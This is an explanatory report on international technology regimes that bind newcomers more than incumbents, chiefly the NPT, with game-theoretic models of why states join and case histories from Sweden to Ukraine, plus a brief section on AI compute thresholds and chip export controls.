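# The Legitimacy and Durability of Technology Regimes That Bind Newcomers but Not Incumbents

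## What it means for a technology rule to bind newcomers but not incumbents

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members by a date. The text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member undertakes never to make or acquire such a device. Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia has taken), the United Kingdom, France and China, which first tested a little over two years before the cutoff. India exploded its first device in May 1974, so it could have joined only by renouncing such devices.

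The rules on missiles, medicines and the chips that train artificial intelligence are also discriminatory regimes, meaning sets of international rules whose burdens fall mainly on states that lack a technology, while those that have it keep their advantage. "Discriminatory" describes only where the burdens fall, whether or not they are justified. An incumbent is a state or firm that already had the technology when governments made the rule. An excluded state is one that the rule keeps from acquiring the technology, or from acquiring it on the same terms as incumbents, whether or not it has signed. The NPT therefore excludes India, which never joined it. The treaty's cutoff date is an example of grandfathering, which means exempting what existed before a set date from a rule that applies to everything after it. Cities do the same when they let old houses keep staircases that the building code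 forbids in new ones.

Even weapons treaties need not discriminate between newcomers and incumbents. The political scientist Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, notes that the chemical and biological weapons treaties impose the same bans on all their members. Under the NPT, international inspection covers all the nuclear facilities of the non-nuclear members, while the five nuclear-armed members accept inspection voluntarily and at only a tiny fraction of their facilities. The five have also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but no institution monitors whether they do.

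### Three ways to discriminate

The NPT openly discriminates between its members by giving them different rights according to their status. In *Unequal power and the institutional design of global governance*, a study of arms control since 1945, Fehl (2013) calls this hierarchy and distinguishes it from exclusivity, which limits membership to a closed club.

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a club of this kind. Seven industrial powers formed it in 1987 to limit exports of missile technology, especially rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. It now has 35 partners, who admit new ones only by consensus, and its growth has largely stalled since the early 2000s, according to SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute. The regime restricts excluded states even if they have signed nothing, because the firms they would like to buy from cannot get an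 export licence.

According to the MTCR, its guidelines treat exports to partners and outsiders alike, and membership does not entitle a state to anyone's technology. On paper, then, a partner's order can be refused as readily as an outsider's. Incumbents still have an advantage because the guidelines restrict exports but not what states build and keep for themselves, so a state that can already make long-range missiles gives up little besides some export income. Partners also decide among themselves what goes on the control list and who can join.

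TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, discriminates without any club or privileged list. Its central rule on medicines requires all members, rich or poor, to grant patents lasting at least twenty years from filing once their transition periods have ended. A country whose companies invent drugs collects royalties and monopoly profits, while a country that makes or imports cheap copies loses an industry or pays more for treatment. Whether a uniform rule can be called discriminatory is open to argument, but this report calls it that because the burden comes from having arrived late.

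These differences affect what an excluded state can ask for. It can demand that the privileged states in a hierarchy give up their privilege, or at least name a date for doing so, and it can ask a club for admission. Under a uniform rule, it can ask only for delays and exceptions. Fehl observes that exclusive institutions need more enforcement power than hierarchies do, such as control over technological resources. A hierarchy relies partly on commitments signed by the states at the bottom of it, whereas a club can put pressure on outsiders only by withholding goods. A club therefore depends on a choke point, an input that few suppliers control and that nobody can build the technology without.

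Actual regimes mix the types. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters of nuclear equipment set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club that now operates alongside the NPT's hierarchy and tightens it. Fehl finds this pattern throughout the history of arms control, with new forms of inequality repeatedly replacing older ones or adding to them.

### Legitimacy, and how to see it

Legitimacy is the belief, among those subject to a rule, that they ought to obey it, apart from any fear of punishment or hope of reward. Tannenwald's definition is almost the same but includes equity. Keeping equity separate is better because a state can think a rule unequal and still think it ought to obey. In Tannenwald's own history of the NPT, for example, the non-nuclear members could accept the inequality while it had a principled basis, which was the promise that it would end.

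Beliefs have to be inferred from votes, protests, rival treaties and the reasons governments give. Egeland (2017) provides the most careful guide to interpreting this evidence in *The Road to Prohibition*, an Oxford thesis on disarmament diplomacy. He borrows from the economist Albert Hirschman the idea that people dissatisfied with an organisation can complain (voice) or leave (exit). Signs of voice include harsh language from normally polite diplomats ("apartheid", "hegemony"), blocked conference documents, envoys called home, and refusal to take on further duties. Signs of exit include building the weapon, making excuses for others who build it, and withdrawing or threatening to withdraw.

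Refusing further duties is probably the most informative of these. A state that has renounced nuclear weapons and fears that its neighbours will get them ought to welcome stricter inspections, so when it rejects them it gives up a benefit to make its point. Tannenwald reports this behaviour among states that support the treaty, and quotes a Brazilian delegate who urged colleagues to avoid any measure that would widen the gap in obligations. Tannenwald also grants that economic interest or security worries may explain part of the refusal.

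Words alone are weaker evidence. Egeland warns that governments use the language of justice to please audiences or to hide other ambitions, so a researcher has to compare what they say with what they do. Some conservative critics in the United States go further and treat complaints about the NPT's unfairness as a cynical excuse for seeking nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that states with no interest in these weapons make the same complaints. This answers the charge of cynicism, at least for those states, but it does not show that the complaints change what anyone does about nuclear weapons.

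In 2017 the dissatisfied states produced a rival treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapon for every state. Egeland records that 122 of them adopted it and that all the nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations. The treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Governments there agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Most supporters of the ban had already renounced the weapon under the NPT, so joining requires little further sacrifice. Their support is good evidence of what they think of the old bargain, but it reveals little about what they would give up to change it.

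A state's stated reasons for objecting to a regime can show whether its complaint is about fairness or safety. On 12 November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the country's supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving the NPT. According to 刁 and 沙达提 (2026), in *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, the assembly said repeated threats against Iran's nuclear capability had shown that the country could no longer place hope in the responsible international bodies. Its complaint was that the regime fails to protect a member, not that it privileges the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

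The number of states that have joined a treaty is a poor measure of how many approve of it. Egeland gives several reasons for this in the case of the NPT, which has about 190 members. The norm against spreading the bomb has grown stronger independently of the treaty's inequality, so staying out, which once carried little penalty, now damages a state's reputation. New states also form at an uneven rate, and small foreign ministries take years to complete the paperwork.

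### Durability, and how to see it

Durability is how long a regime keeps restraining the states that its makers wanted to restrain, which can differ from how long its text remains in force. On 11 May 1995 the NPT's members decided to extend the treaty indefinitely, but that decision does not by itself prevent anyone from building a bomb.

The number of acquisitions, violations, exits and exemptions shows how well such a rule has held up. By those measures the NPT has held up well. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, four more than the treaty recognises, and one member, North Korea, has announced its withdrawal (in 2003). But most of the treaty's 190 members were never likely to seek nuclear weapons, so their compliance does not show that the treaty restrained them. A better test is its record with the more than thirty states that have at some time explored acquiring nuclear weapons, although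 some of them would have stopped without it.

Exemptions belong on the list because they can undermine a rule that remains in force. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had made full international inspection a condition of supply to non-nuclear states. In 2008, as Carnegie Endowment (2013) recounts, its members followed the United States in exempting India, which was outside the NPT and had a growing arsenal. No treaty text changed and nobody broke a rule, but India, whose nuclear test had prompted the group's creation, could now buy what the group existed to deny it. Pakistan asked for the same exemption and did not get it. According to Tannenwald, Pakistan then cited India's exemption as its reason for blocking talks on a ban on producing bomb material.

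A regime can last without much legitimacy. The NPT had lasted more than 45 years by Tannenwald's count, with complaints of unfairness at every stage. Threats, rewards or control of a choke point can sustain such a regime. Self-interest can too, since a state may resent the five recognised nuclear powers and still prefer that its neighbours stay without nuclear weapons. Egeland adds that protest itself can help preserve the regime. Protest came in three waves (1975–1978, 1991–1999 and 2013–2017), and in the first two the protesters won new forums and new promises of disarmament, which restored enough goodwill for the unequal order to continue. But on this account each settlement required larger promises, which the nuclear powers were never going to keep, and so left more resentment for the next round.

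A rule can also be legitimate without being durable. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons imposes equal duties on its members and has their warm support, but it restrains none of the nine states that have nuclear weapons.

If legitimacy does affect durability, low legitimacy may weaken a regime before any more states build bombs. Egeland argues that low legitimacy does not necessarily cause a state to build weapons, but makes it easier to justify doing so and makes other states less willing to punish it. A regime in that condition would lose its ability to add and enforce rules even while few states broke them. The NPT now shows signs of this trouble. Disputes stymied its 2026 review conference (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026), and six months later Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found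 members divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

### Compliance, defection and renegotiation

An excluded state complies if it obeys the rule, whatever its motive. Its compliance cost is what it gives up by obeying, above all the security or income that the technology would have brought. This cost may be close to zero for a small state with no reactors and no enemies.

Defection covers refusing to join, breaking the rule secretly or openly, and withdrawing. India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme as a member until its discovery in 1991, and North Korea withdrew. India did not violate the treaty, since it never signed it, but its refusal is included here because in all three cases the regime failed to restrain a state that its makers wanted to restrain.

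Renegotiation means changing the rule, its interpretation or one state's place in it by agreement. India's exemption is an example of the third. The excluded states have almost no chance of changing the text of the NPT, because an amendment needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states as well as a majority of the members. These states have therefore bargained over side documents instead. Arab governments, for instance, would not let the treaty's 1995 extension pass without a vote until they had secured a resolution calling on all states in the Middle East to join, which would include Israel.

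Some conduct fits none of these neatly, most commonly hedging, in which a state follows the rules while acquiring the means to break them quickly. Enriching uranium for reactors is lawful under the NPT, but the same plants can enrich it for bombs. Egeland notes that Japan's civilian industry could produce a weapon within months. Such a state complies because it has no weapon, but the regime's margin of safety is a matter of months, and any judgement of its durability should account for that.

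Threats to leave are also ambiguous. Yugoslavia threatened to quit the NPT in the 1970s, then stayed and worked with other non-aligned states to reform the disarmament talks, so its threat turned out to be voice. Iran's threat is unresolved. Members of its parliament were debating both withdrawal and a change of nuclear doctrine in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Withdrawal itself can serve as protest. *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?* (Pretorius and Sauer, 2022) treats it as a political tool for moving disarmament forward. A state that left for that reason and built no weapons would have defected from the treaty while still observing its main prohibition. How a state handles the technology after leaving is therefore a better guide than its letter of withdrawal.

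### Training computation and AI chips

In artificial intelligence, governments can most easily count or withhold computation and the chips that perform it. A developer trains a model by running data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, so that its predictions improve. The computation this takes is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common estimate for language models is six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data: two to run the token through the model and four to work out the adjustments. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An advanced AI chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 10,000 of them would need about two and a half weeks. A compute threshold is an amount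 of training computation above which a legal duty or a ban applies. Like TRIPS, it can set the same number for everyone and still weigh most on those who have yet to reach it. If it exempts models trained before a certain date, it grandfathers incumbents as the NPT does. Controls on chip exports are closer to the missile club, and they can draw on a highly concentrated supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Computation is an imperfect measure of a model's ability, however, because better training methods let later developers reach the same performance with fewer operations.

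## Why a state would accept unequal terms

Many states gave up little by renouncing nuclear weapons under the NPT, but Sweden joined even though it had a weapons programme. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008) explains both kinds of decision with one model, in which the incumbents offer other states only as much as it takes to secure their compliance.

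### The price of one state's compliance

Verdier begins with two hostile, unarmed neighbours. A state that arms alone gains *z*, the value of the weapon against its rival, and pays *c* to build it. Its unarmed rival loses *z*. If both arm, the advantages cancel and each is left with −*c*. If neither arms, both get zero. As long as *z* is greater than *c*, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by arming whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did.

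The incumbents then offer each neighbour a contract. A neighbour that joins receives a reward *a* if inspectors do not catch it cheating and suffers a penalty *s* if they do. A neighbour that stays out suffers a penalty *d*. The chance that cheating goes undetected is *q*. In the NPT, the reward is access to civil nuclear technology, the penalty for staying out is the loss of nuclear fuel and equipment, and the penalty for cheating begins with referral to the UN Security Council.

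Joining has to be at least as good as refusing. If the rival complies, a state that also complies gets *a*, while one that refuses and arms gets *z* − *c* − *d*. It therefore joins only if

*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*.

If the rival stays out and arms, the state compares *a* − *z* with −*c* − *d*, which rearranges to the same condition.

The contract must also make it unprofitable to sign, take the reward and build the weapon in secret. A cheat gains *z* − *c*. It keeps the reward with probability *q*; otherwise it loses the reward and suffers *s*. Complying is at least as good if *a* ≥ *z* − *c* + *qa* − (1 − *q*)*s*, or

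*a* ≥ (*z* − *c*)/(1 − *q*) − *s*.

Incumbents who want to spend as little as possible will meet both conditions exactly. For a given *d*, they offer *a* = *z* − *c* − *d* and threaten *s* = *q*(*z* − *c*)/(1 − *q*) + *d*. The table shows the results for a state with a moderate rivalry (*z* = 4) and one with an intense rivalry (*z* = 8), with *d* fixed at 1.

| Case | Reward at *z* = 4 | Cheating penalty at *z* = 4 | Reward at *z* = 8 | Cheating penalty at *z* = 8 |
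|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 2, *q* = 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Weaker inspection: *q* = 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Free to build: *c* = 0, *q* = 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 |

Doubling *z* from 4 to 8 multiplies the reward by five, because the building cost and the penalty for staying out already offset the first three units of *z*. The cheating penalty grows more slowly, since a cheat who is caught also forfeits the reward. At *z* = 8, a caught cheat loses 7.5 in total. With an 80% chance of detection, the expected loss is 6, which equals the gain from cheating. Weaker inspection doesn't change the reward needed to get a state to sign, but it makes cheating much harder to deter. If the weapon costs nothing to build, every reward rises by 2, because a state no longer saves money by going without it.

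If the penalty for staying out, *d*, rises from 1 to 3, the incumbents can cut the reward at *z* = 8 from 5 to 3. But they must also raise the cheating penalty from 2.5 to 4.5, because a state that joined mainly to avoid punishment has less reward to lose if it cheats.

In the model, Verdier assumes that merely making a threat costs the incumbents something, since otherwise they could threaten an extreme punishment and never have to reward anyone. The solution above also requires a unit of reward to cost them exactly as much as a unit of both threats together. Verdier concedes that this is a knife-edge condition, and works with it because the NPT does combine a reward with both penalties.

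### Common terms, side deals and exclusion

Incumbents facing many rivalries can write one treaty for everyone or bargain with states one at a time. A single treaty gives more than necessary to any state that would have signed for less. Separate deals avoid this, but each takes time and effort to negotiate.

Suppose that five states from different rivalries have *z* values of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. With *c* = 2 and *d* = 1 they need rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A treaty generous enough for all five pays out 25, while separate deals pay out 15. If each negotiation costs 1.5, the totals are 26.5 and 22.5. A mixture is cheaper than either: a treaty that offers everyone 2, which satisfies the first two states, plus a side deal to top up each of the other three, for a total of 22. (These sums leave out the cost of making threats.)

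Now suppose each state's compliance is worth 6 to the incumbents. They would have to give up 6.5 to bring in the fifth state, so they leave it out and impose the penalty *d* on it. The penalty will not make the fifth state join, but without the penalty the other four would each want one more unit to join.

Verdier sees the same three groups in the nuclear regime. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco ratified quickly on the common terms. Norway gave up the nuclear option under American protection, which Verdier counts as a side deal even though it came through the NATO alliance. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out. Verdier puts Sweden in the first group, although under the model a capable state outside any alliance should have been hard to win over. Sorting states after they have decided is easy, so testing the model requires a measure of the strength of a rivalry that is independent of the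 decision.

### The ratification record

For that test Verdier used yearly data on up to 157 countries, excluding the five recognised nuclear powers. Verdier used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for studying the time until an event, to estimate how each characteristic of a country changed its chance of ratifying in a given year if it had not yet ratified. Verdier counted a country as having an enduring rivalry if it had fought at least six militarised disputes with the same opponent over twenty years, and used wealth and population as proxies for the ability to afford a bomb.

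| Characteristic | Change in the yearly chance of ratifying |
|---|---|
| Enduring rivalry | −41% |
| Superpower defence guarantee | +71% |
| Membership of the Rio Pact | −57% |
| Income per head, one standard deviation higher | −35% |
| Population, one standard deviation higher | −23% |
| US aid per head, one standard deviation higher | +4% |
| The years 1991–2002 | +131% |

The estimated effects of rivalry, guarantees and affordability have the signs the model predicts. But 151 of the 157 countries ratified, so the figures mostly describe how long states delayed rather than whether they refused for good. The guarantee result is also fragile. In Verdier's first test, neither hostility between neighbours nor a guarantee had a statistically significant effect. Both became significant only after Verdier separated out the Rio Pact, the defence treaty between the United States and Latin American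 countries, whose members ratified later than others. Verdier has no ready explanation for this beyond the region's love-hate relationship with Washington.

From 1977 to 1991, the yearly chance of ratifying was about half what it was before and after. Verdier attributes the drop to weak inspections and to a split in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which did not meet for thirteen years. Weaker threats do make joining less attractive in the model. But incumbents who find it harder to punish outsiders should offer them more to join, and these incumbents did not. Because a single variable covers all fifteen years, it also includes the effects of everything else that changed during that time. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), however, dates the credibility of American sanctions from the late 1970s, when Verdier says the threat collapsed.

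Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, argues instead that states are reluctant to give up nuclear weapons unless they expect others to comply, so they join when the regime looks effective. He finds that American pressure does not explain well when they joined. In Verdier's model, by contrast, a state needs the same reward whether or not a neighbouring rival has signed. Verdier's own data support Kaplow only in part. They contain weak evidence that countries ratified sooner when their neighbours had, but none that a larger total membership drew in others. Researchers have not settled the question. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, counts five competing groups of explanations: security, outside pressure, norms, the benefits a treaty offers and domestic politics.

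### Joining because the old alternative has gone

Every state that joins in Verdier's model is better off than it would be without a regime. In the first example, both neighbours would arm without a regime and end up with −2 each, but under the regime each gets 1 when *z* = 4. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that real states can join a regime freely even when it leaves them worse off than before.

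Gruber's main case is the European Monetary System, which limited movements between European currencies. *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* (Gruber, 1999) argues that Italy and Britain would have preferred to keep floating exchange rates. But France and Germany were able to set up a system without them, and once that was clear, the old arrangement was no longer available, so Italy and Britain had to choose between joining and being left behind. *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (Gruber, 1999) makes the same argument about Mexico and Canada, which entered the North American Free Trade Agreement even though they intensely disliked it and nobody bullied them into joining.

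Being left behind works much like Verdier's *d*, except that nobody has to threaten it or spend resources imposing it. It depends on what Gruber, in *Ruling the World*, calls "go-it-alone power", which means that the winners would still benefit if the losers stayed out. A trade bloc can meet that condition, but a weapons ban meets it less well, because the incumbents lose what they wanted from the ban if a state such as India stays out and arms. The argument fits the supply side of the nuclear regime better. If all the exporters of reactors and fuel sell only to treaty members, a state can no longer stay outside and still buy them, even if it would prefer to. This works only while all the exporters keep to that policy, which they did not do after 1977.

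Gruber (2003), in *Power Politics and the Institutionalization of International Relations*, also suggests why such regimes might last. He argues that their founders leave the terms loose on purpose, so that unhappy members can soften the rules and have less cause to attack them. The European Monetary System, for example, allowed periodic changes to its exchange rates. The usual explanation for loose terms is that negotiators cannot foresee everything, and a flexible clause fits both explanations equally well. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praises the insight in Gruber's larger theory into why states join, but disputes its explanation of why they have grown less inclined to balance against powerful rivals.

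### How far the assumptions hold

Verdier treats the incumbents as one actor and sees no reason to think that how much they valued non-proliferation changed over time. The archives contradict both assumptions. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, found that in 1969 President Nixon ordered "no arm twisting" to make other states ratify. His adviser Henry Kissinger secretly told Japan that Washington did not want it to ratify, so that China would remain unsure of Japan's nuclear intentions. India's nuclear test in May 1974 led Washington to reverse this policy. American officials began hinting to Italy and Japan that nuclear supplies would be less secure outside the treaty. Canada, which had no nuclear weapons, went further and would not consider Italy's request for uranium until Italy ratified the treaty. Italy did so in May 1975, and its prime minister, Aldo Moro, said that Western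 suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned" deliveries on ratification. Japan ratified in June 1976.

This supports Verdier's idea that penalties for staying out move states to join, but a supplier outside the nuclear club could impose such a penalty by itself, and the United States could have applied pressure years before it chose to. A researcher who assumes that incumbents are always equally willing to enforce the rules may therefore mistake a change in policy for a change in the incumbents' power or in the joining state's circumstances.

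The model also assumes that every threat and promise is credible. On threats, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* reports that American sanctions have deterred states from starting weapons programmes but have not stopped programmes already under way. Verdier's formula suggests one reason. A state that has nearly finished its weapon has already spent most of *c*, so giving up saves it little, and at *z* = 8 the amount needed to secure its compliance rises from 5 towards 7.

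Promises may be the weaker side. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, uses the cases of Ukraine, Libya, North Korea and Iran to argue that the nuclear regime has failed to protect states that gave up their weapons and to keep policy consistent from one administration to the next. A contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable cites President Trump's overturning of the Iran deal as an example of how tempting it is to break commitments made by a president of the other party. If such doubts lead a state at *z* = 8 to think a promise has only an even chance of surviving, the incumbents must promise 10 to get the effect of 5, and they may prefer to leave that state out.

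In the model, both sides know the values of *z* and *c*, and the incumbents make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) describes negotiations in which governments hide the least they would accept and hold out for more. A state with *z* = 4 would like the incumbents to believe it has *z* = 8, since its side deal would then be worth 5 instead of 1. Fearon adds that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the more reason they have to hold out for better terms. Italy tried to hold out before it gave in. It asked for a waiver that would have brought its inspection agreement into force, and so protected its fuel supply, without Italy having to ratify the treaty. The Americans and Europeans refused.

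Finally, the payoffs don't depend on how a state's terms compare with those of the incumbents. A government that objects to the inequality itself would need a larger reward, but so would a government with a dangerous neighbour, and an outside observer couldn't tell the two apart. Verdier attributes India's refusal to an unusually high compliance cost, while other scholars blame the discrimination itself. India demanded that the nuclear powers disarm in return for its signature. Verdier judges that the superpowers would not have agreed, partly because disarming would undermine their side deals with allies that had given up the bomb in return for nuclear protection. Those allies would have to reconsider if their protectors disarmed.

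## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the states that complied

India was one of 25 states that did not support the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) when the United Nations General Assembly voted on the text in June 1968. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, four states voted against it (Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia) and 21 abstained, including India, France, Brazil and Argentina. Of these, only India is still outside the treaty. A vote in favour was also a poor predictor of what a government would do. South Africa voted yes, then built six nuclear weapons before it joined in 1991.

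### The bargain, article by article

Articles I and II contain the main prohibition. Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever" (UNODA text), and not to help any non-nuclear state make them. Under Article II, a non-nuclear state promises not to receive them, make them or seek help in making them. Article I does not stop the five recognised powers from building more for themselves. Its ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear states, so the United States could go on helping Britain with its nuclear force. American bombs could also stay on bases in West Germany as long as Americans kept custody, because the article forbids handing over weapons or control but not stationing weapons abroad.

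Article III requires every non-nuclear member to accept IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. These safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use anywhere under the state's control. The article's second paragraph bars all members from supplying nuclear material, or the equipment for processing it, to any non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover the material involved. But a buyer outside the treaty could accept inspections of what it bought and run other plants without them. Exporters later closed this gap by supplying only buyers that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material.

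For two decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked what governments chose to declare. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 the agency committed itself to verifying that declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it approved an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access. The protocol binds only states that accept it, so a dissatisfied state can protest by refusing.

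In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. It doesn't list any civilian technology as off-limits to members. Article V also offered non-nuclear members the use of peaceful nuclear explosions, for work such as digging canals, at a price that excluded research costs, but none ever accepted.

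Article VI commits every member, nuclear or not, to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. It sets no deadline and does not require the negotiations to succeed.

Hunt (2022), in *The Nuclear Club*, describes the cutoff date in Article IX as the closing of the official club to new entrants.

Article X gave the treaty an initial term of twenty-five years. The first joint American and Soviet drafts had proposed an unlimited term, but Italy and other American allies objected. At the end of the twenty-five years, a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They could not vote to end it outright, but the excluded states knew when they signed that the incumbents would need their votes to extend the treaty.

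### Sweden

Most members never wanted nuclear weapons, so the treaty mattered most for the few states that might have built them. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk, writes in the magazine Asterisk that in early 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China, India, Israel and South Africa built them, though not all within the ten years. The other four joined the treaty and complied.

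Sweden had gone furthest of those four. It began research on a bomb in 1945, belonged to no alliance and had its own uranium. Its engineers planned reactors that would run on that uranium and produce plutonium as well as power. American policy undercut the plan well before the treaty existed. Under a 1956 civil cooperation agreement, the United States offered enriched fuel and proven reactor designs on condition that Sweden use them only for peaceful purposes, and the Swedish designs came to look expensive by comparison. The governing Social Democrats were divided over the bomb. The armed forces had asked for it in the 1950s but grew less keen when they realised it would compete with aircraft for funding. Swedish planners also assumed, without any written guarantee, that the United States would have to intervene if the Soviet Union tried to occupy Scandinavia. Sweden signed the treaty in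 August 1968 and ratified it in January 1970.

Sweden faced little threat beyond the loss of American fuel and technology. Verdier counts it among the states that joined on the common terms alone, but years earlier it had received something close to a side deal, in fuel and informal protection. By 1968 compliance was a modest burden. The treaty could still give Sweden some assurance that other states capable of building nuclear weapons, above all West Germany, would be under the same ban.

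### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea sought the bomb because it feared losing American protection. In 1971 President Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions stationed there. According to a secret report to Henry Kissinger, which appears in the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part I* (2017), President Park Chung-hee had instructed scientists to build bombs by 1977. In June 1975, as *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* recounts, Park told *The Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop its own weapons if the United States removed its nuclear umbrella.

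South Korea's programme depended on a French plant for reprocessing, which means separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. The treaty, which South Korea had ratified in April 1975, permitted such a plant under inspection. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott* gave Kissinger the choice of continuing to press Seoul directly or making no further effort and relying on its treaty obligations, IAEA safeguards and the exporters' controls.

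Washington kept pressing Seoul to cancel the purchase. Assistant Secretary Philip Habib urged it to do so in September, according to a US Department of State (1975) cable, and another department cable reports that the acting secretary raised the matter with South Korea's ambassador in December. A White House memorandum in the National Security Archive warned that the plant could make it hard to sustain domestic support for the security relationship. American officials could also hold up loans and fuel for South Korea's power reactors. If Seoul complied, it would keep both American protection and civil nuclear cooperation. It gave up the plant in January 1976.

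France might still have insisted on the sale. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that the American effort required French and Canadian help. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* concludes that a regime led by Washington could succeed only if Washington persuaded its own allies to forgo such profits. Even then, Park did not stop at once. Hayes and Moon, in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, date his failed effort from 1972 to 1978.

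Taiwan's promises proved less reliable. It ratified the treaty in 1970 and kept accepting inspections after losing its UN seat to Beijing in 1971. According to the Carnegie Endowment, its nuclear authorities approached French and Belgian companies about a reprocessing plant in 1973, then pledged to suspend the attempt after an American team visited. In 1976 Washington learned of new talks with European firms. Kissinger had a protest delivered, and Taiwan's foreign ministry declared that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". American officials confronted Taiwan again in 1977 and 1978. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, Taiwan left them unsure whether it had really stopped.

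Taiwan relied on the United States for arms, reactors and fuel, so it had a great deal to lose, and it hedged. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) describes a plan to assemble everything needed to build a weapon within a few months, presumably too fast for Beijing or Washington to prevent. The plan ended in January 1988, when the United States smuggled out Chang Hsien-yi, a scientist who had been informing on the programme. The story reached the press, and under American pressure Taiwan handed over its heavy water and other equipment.

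Restraining this one dependent government took some fifteen years and good intelligence, some of which came from West German diplomats and members of Taiwan's elite, according to the National Security Archive. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) argues that preventing an ally from starting a weapons programme is easier than stopping one under way, and that an ally's economic and technological dependence gives more leverage than the alliance does. The South Korean and Taiwanese cases both fit the first claim. The second is harder to judge from them because both governments stood to lose protection, reactors and fuel all at once.

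### South Africa and Ukraine

American pressure did not stop South Africa from building a bomb. In the second half of the 1970s the United States withheld reactor fuel and demanded that South Africa join the treaty, but South Africa enriched its own uranium. The pressure may still have helped keep South Africa from testing or announcing the weapon. According to Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller show that the United States pursued this goal once it had failed to prevent the weapon.

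South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons when the danger it faced receded. In December 1988 it agreed with Cuba and Angola on the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola and on independence for Namibia, and Soviet support for its enemies was fading. President F. W. de Klerk took office the next year and ended the weapons programme. Engineers dismantled the six bombs, and in July 1991 the country joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state. It could hope that disarming would help end its diplomatic and economic isolation. It is also plausible that the white government had a less creditable motive and did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the Black majority that would soon govern. Under either explanation, the weapons had lost most of their value to the government before it gave them up.

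Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads and thousands of smaller ones when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The smaller ones had gone to Russia by May 1992. Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not fire the missiles, although its engineers and factories might eventually have made that possible. The United States and Russia both wanted the remaining warheads moved to Russia. They could threaten to isolate Ukraine at a time when it depended on Russian energy and needed Western money.

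In return for giving up the nuclear warheads on its territory, Ukraine received relief on its energy debts, American funds for dismantling missiles, and reactor fuel in exchange for the warheads' uranium. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the NPT on the same day, and the last warheads left the country in 1996.

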